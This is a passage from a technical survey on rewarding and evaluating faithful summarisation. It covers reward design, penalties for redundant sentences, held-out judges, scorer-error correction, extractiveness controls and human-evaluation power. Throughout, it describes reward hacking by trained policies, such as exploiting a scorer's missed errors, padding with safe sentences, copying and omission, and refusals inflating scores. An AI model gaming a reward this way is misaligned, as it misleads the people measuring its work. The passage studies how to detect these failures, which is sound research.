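The share of prompts that ask for creative writing also falls during training, from 95% at the start to 5% by the end. Yu and colleagues expected that starting with strict factual tasks would make training less stable, and that dropping creative tasks altogether would make the model forget how to do them.

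The table gives results for a policy that also started from Qwen3-4B. The last two columns are scores on two parts of Arena-Hard.

| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
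| *HARPO* | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training with the faithfulness reward alone soon made the summaries shorter and the model worse at everything else. With the writing reward alone, the summaries kept getting longer and hallucinations more than tripled. *HARPO* came close to the lowest hallucination rate and improved on the original model in the other two tests.

The hallucination rates are probably too low, because they come from the same reward model that was used to train the policy. On RAGTruth's human-labelled test summaries, this model detected only 60.8% of the unfaithful ones. When it misses an error, the policy gets the full writing reward for an unfaithful summary, so training can favour well-written errors that the model doesn't detect.

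It is also unclear how much the conditional reward contributed. With a constant mix of tasks instead of a gradually changing one, the hallucination rate was 4.09% and the creative writing score was 23.65, no better than averaging the two rewards. The order of the tasks therefore seems to matter at least as much as the conditional reward. The team ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

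### Penalties for sentences that add nothing

Scoring each sentence separately gives the model more precise feedback, but it can also reward the model for every safe sentence it adds. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found this with small reasoning models (up to 1.7 billion parameters), which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered questions about a given text. If the final answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning earned 1 point if a scorer found it faithful to the text and lost 1 point if not. If the answer was wrong, every sentence lost 1 point.

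The models began to write steps that were correct but added nothing. One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The reasoning repeated that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, and that this "aligns with the provided knowledge". It included both birth dates but never compared them.

Nie and colleagues therefore added an information-gain penalty. For each faithful sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence counts as redundant and loses 0.2 points for each time the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence. The first repetition earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. They had first tried adding up penalties for all similar earlier sentences, but this penalised long texts too heavily. Another penalty discourages repeated sequences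 of words.

During training, the information-gain penalty applied in 10% to 16% of cases, depending on the model. Its benefit was small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9% and accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing the penalty for repeated words lowered them further, to 74.1% and 54.7, so verbal repetition may have been the bigger problem.

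A policy can avoid a similarity penalty by rewording its sentences until their similarity falls below the threshold, or by adding a new trivial fact each time. The penalty also doesn't prevent omission, since a very short summary contains no repetition. Nie and colleagues had some protection against these problems because the final answer had to be right, but a summary has no single right answer to check.

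A more direct approach is to reward only information, as the vacuity test of Pham and colleagues does for single sentences. *MaxIM* applies a graded version to whole summaries. A second model predicts something that the summary should help with, such as the answer to a later question, once with the summary and once without it. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer with the summary divided by its probability without it. If the summary raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A vague summary that leaves it at 0.2 gets no reward, and neither does a true statement that the second model could have guessed.

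A model trained on this reward alone can still invent text, so *MaxIM* adds a second reward for how closely the summary reflects its source. The two rewards limit each other, since a summary has to be useful for answering the questions and also faithful to the source. But a fact that none of the questions depends on counts only towards the second reward, so the choice of questions largely determines what the model can safely leave out.

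## Checking whether a gain is real

Copying, omission and padding can all raise a faithfulness score, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the summaries have improved. Checking a gain requires summaries from both the old and new systems of documents that weren't used for training or for choosing settings.

1. Score both sets of summaries with a held-out scorer, meaning one that had no role in selection or training.
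2. Measure how much the summaries copy, how long they are, how often the system refuses, and how many of the main points they cover.
3. Ask people to check the summaries against the source without telling them which system wrote which.
4. Put cheaper alternatives, such as plain beam search or a stronger model, through the same checks.

### A scorer from another family

*FactPEGASUS* (2022) shows why a gain should be checked with a scorer that played no part in training. The paper compares its summariser, also called FactPEGASUS, with one trained to ignore words that DAE marked as unsupported. On XSum, DAE found errors in 35.5% of the DAE-trained model's sentences and 38.7% of FactPEGASUS's. On FactCC, which had been used to choose FactPEGASUS's pre-training material, FactPEGASUS scored 34.3 and the other model 25.4. Each model therefore did better on the scorer used in its own training. People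 judged 39.7% of FactPEGASUS's summaries factual and 32.0% of the other model's, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Repeating this comparison at regular intervals helps during reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks how far apart the two judges' scores are and what share of checklist items only the training judge accepts.

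In their study of checklist rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues scored the model with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the training reward was still rising at or near the last checkpoint, but the panel's reward had peaked in the middle of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not produce this decline.

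The panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did (macro-F1 of 79 to 81, against 80). An evaluation judge may therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than the training judge, because the policy hasn't learned to exploit the evaluation judge's particular mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, collected the answers it then wrote, and measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the checklist. In all four main runs, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Using the method for summaries would require a checklist of key facts for each document.

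### How much a panel adds

Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge entailment, the task behind many faithfulness scorers. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

On one dataset, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/*r*, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the panel may do better on clear errors.

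It is uncertain how much it helps to use judges from a different model family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Contrary to its hypothesis, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that family did not explain the shared errors. Using one or two judges from other families is sensible, but human checks are still needed even when all the judges agree.

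### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

A yes/no scorer's pass rate is not the share of faithful summaries. If *s* is the share of faithful summaries that it accepts and *f* the share of unfaithful ones, then

true share = (pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a human-labelled sample. The scorer in the reranking example accepts 90% of faithful summaries and 20% of unfaithful ones, so a pass rate of 76% means that 80% of the summaries are faithful, since (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80.

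The correction fails if training changes the kind of errors the summariser makes. Suppose 80% of the summaries are still faithful after training, but the remaining errors are subtler and the scorer now accepts half of them. The pass rate rises to 82%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 89%, although the share of faithful summaries hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises measuring the judge's accuracy on each model and treating a large difference as a warning. In practice, this means having people label summaries from both systems.

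### What to report beside the score

Researchers should report the faithfulness score alongside density and coverage (the measures of copying), average length, the number of supported claims per summary, and the share of key facts included. They should also count every document, including those the system refused to summarise. Suppose the old system summarises 100 documents and 82 of the summaries are faithful. The new one refuses 20 documents and writes 72 faithful summaries of the other 80. If refusals are left out, its score is 90% instead of 82%, but readers get ten fewer faithful summaries.

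### Comparing with a system that copies as much

If copying has increased, the next question is whether the new system is more faithful than a simpler one that copies equally often. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues developed a way to test this in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022). They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries and trained a BART model on each group, without using any method to improve faithfulness. Three people then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

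On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline for a news item, coverage rose from 50.3% for the most abstractive model to 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9% for the other three. Faithfulness rose with it, from 71.8% to 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%. Joining these four points gives a trade-off curve, and a method improves faithfulness beyond what more copying would achieve only if it lies above the curve.

The values in the control column below are linearly interpolated between neighbouring points. Loss truncation, for example, has a coverage of 79.6%, which is 44% of the way from 73.6% to 86.9%. The control's faithfulness is therefore 44% of the way from 86.7% to 89.2%, or 87.8%.

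| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control with equal coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Masking words with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and masking beat ordinary training by three to four points, but neither beat the control. On WikiHow, a collection of instructions, masking was slightly above the curve and loss truncation was below it.

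Ladhak and colleagues' Gigaword figures don't fully support their conclusion that most of the improvement came from copying. The curve of faithfulness against copying is fairly flat in this region, so extra copying accounts for only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points gained by loss truncation. The rest of the gain brought the model up to the curve, which ordinary training had fallen short of. The comparison still counts against loss truncation, because training on a more extractive quarter of the data would have worked as well. With 200 articles, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

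Their own selector takes one summary from each of the four models and picks the most abstractive one that a retrained FactCC accepts. When human judgements replaced FactCC, 98.0% of the selected summaries were faithful at a coverage of 63.6%. The candidates were therefore good enough, and the scorer was the main limitation.

Some later methods also passed this kind of test. FactPEGASUS was above the Gigaword curve in human ratings. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (2023) reports better scores without more copying. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), faithfulness rose as the summaries became more abstractive, though the faithfulness scores came from DAE. People found the rejection method's summaries more factual than those of ordinary training in 39.3% of comparisons and less factual in 23.3%. The gap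 was smaller against loss truncation, at 32.0% to 26.0%.

These scores come from models that are now outdated, but the test still works. It needs four extra training runs and reference summaries that vary in how much they copy.

### Faithfulness at a fixed level of copying

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues avoid the extra training in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, published in 2023. They make a single model copy more or less while it writes. Each fragment *f* that it copies from the source multiplies the summary's probability by

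2^(−|*f*|² / *h*²)

where |*f*| is the fragment's length in words and *h* sets the strength of the penalty. If *h* is 4, copying four words halves the probability and copying eight words in a row divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments divide it only by 4. Inverting the formula rewards copying instead.

MINT measures abstractiveness as 1 minus an average of several kinds of word overlap with the source. For each setting, people judged one random sentence from each of 600 summaries. Without a penalty, a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail had a MINT score of 17.6%, and 91.2% of the judged sentences were faithful. The share of faithful sentences fell to 87.0% at a MINT score of 43.5%, and to 76.7% at a score of 70.8%.

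A straight line through such points estimates a model's faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness. The estimate was 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for one trained on XSum, so the XSum model's low faithfulness can't be due only to its more abstractive style. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because even a strong reward for copying lowered that model's abstractiveness (MINT) score only to 55.8%.

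Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single score, (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness)/3. BART scored higher on it than an older summariser that was slightly more faithful (92.5% against BART's 91.2%) but copied almost everything. However, the CNN/DailyMail model scored best at its most abstractive setting, where 23% of the judged sentences were unfaithful. Comparing faithfulness at equal abstractiveness is safer than using a score in which one can offset the other.

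### Blind human judgement

Raters need the full source and the summaries in random order, without system names or scores. Raters also need screening. Dreyer and colleagues tested crowdworkers on spotting factual errors, accepted only the 15% who passed, and kept checking them on summaries whose correct labels were known.

Even careful human labels can be too generous. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In August 2026, *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou) tested whether human labels follow this rule. Five language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored each sentence separately as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). If annotators apply the rule, their labels should correlate better with a summary's lowest sentence score than with its mean sentence score.

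The correlations below are for the largest judge. The last two columns cover summaries that people labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected a sentence, either the same one or different ones.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean fits better | Faithful summaries that all judges questioned | Errors confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
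| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 sentences |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues call this averaging bias, but the clearest results, which come from two benchmarks, are weak evidence for it. HaluEval counts original reference summaries as faithful and altered versions as unfaithful, so its labels don't reflect annotators' impressions. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and more than half of the sentences sampled from it were fragments.

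A judge's mistakes can also favour the mean, because one wrongly rejected sentence reduces the minimum to 0 but only lowers the mean. On 100 hand-checked summaries, the judges' error rates were low enough to rule this out. On the two AggreFact sets, the margins of error mostly extend past the highest error rate that would rule it out. The errors confirmed by hand are firmer evidence that labels miss problems, whether annotators tolerate small errors or overlook them.

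Labelling each sentence helps but doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues split 10,270 sentences with human labels into about five facts each. The mean fact score again fitted the labels better than the minimum, for all five judges on both datasets. One sentence labelled faithful said that support for a resolution was unanimous, but the source said only that "the ayes have it". All five judges rejected at least one fact in 13.9% of the faithful sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. Hand checks of ten such sentences from each dataset confirmed errors in four and five of them, respectively. If those small samples are typical, at least about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error.

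If raters judge by overall impression, padding a summary with safe sentences could raise its human rating as well as its automatic score. Raters should therefore check the names, numbers, conditions and other claims in each sentence, and a fixed rule should turn their answers into a label for the summary.

### How many summaries to check

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. For two shares of unfaithful summaries, *p* and *q*, the number of summaries needed from each system is about

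7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 900 summaries per system. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes only about 200.

Most studies use far fewer summaries than they need to detect a small gain. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that the median human evaluation uses 100 texts. With 100 summaries per system, the chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15% is only about 15%. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found a similar problem in ratings of summary content, where the chance of detecting a small difference was about 20% with 100 examples and about 50% with 500.

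Testing both systems on the same documents can reduce the number of documents needed. If the new system corrects 10% of the summaries and introduces errors in 5%, about 460 documents are enough, because the analysis can ignore those where both systems get the same result. Asking three people to judge each summary makes its label more reliable, but 300 summaries judged this way are still a sample of 300, not 900.

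### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

How large a gain looks can depend on the baseline. When Wan and colleagues had people rate CNN/DailyMail summaries, reranked beam search scored far above random sampling but barely above plain beam search. If a system switches from sampling to reranked beam search, only the lead over plain beam search comes from the reranker.

Using a better model may also make the training unnecessary. For example, training BART on Ye and colleagues' preference pairs only brought it about level with LLaMA-3.2 without such training on XSum, and the smallest model in *TrueBrief* still did worse than the next size up after DPO. Training the smaller model can still be worthwhile if the larger one costs too much to run, or if the smaller one ends up outperforming it, as Song and colleagues' model did.

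### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises but the held-out score does not | The system exploits one scorer's mistakes | Have people check summaries on which the scorers disagree |
| Density rises along with the score | The model copies more | Compare it with a control that copies as much |
| Summaries contain fewer supported claims | The model leaves out anything risky | Count the key facts that remain |
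| Summaries get longer but cover no more key facts | Padding | Compare the number of errors per summary, not only the share of supported claims |
| Refusals or empty summaries increase | The scorer accepts refusals, or the score ignores them | Count faithful summaries over all documents |
| The same phrase appears in many summaries | A content-free phrase raises the score | Score the phrase on its own |
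| The score is near its maximum but people still find many errors | The scorer can't detect the remaining errors | Change the scorer before training further |
| The gain appears only against random sampling | A weak baseline | Add beam search and a stronger model |
| A gain of a few points rests on 100 human-rated summaries | Possibly chance | Rate more summaries, using the same documents for both systems |
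| Raters accept whole summaries but reject single claims in them | Labels based on overall impression | Derive each summary's label from its claims |
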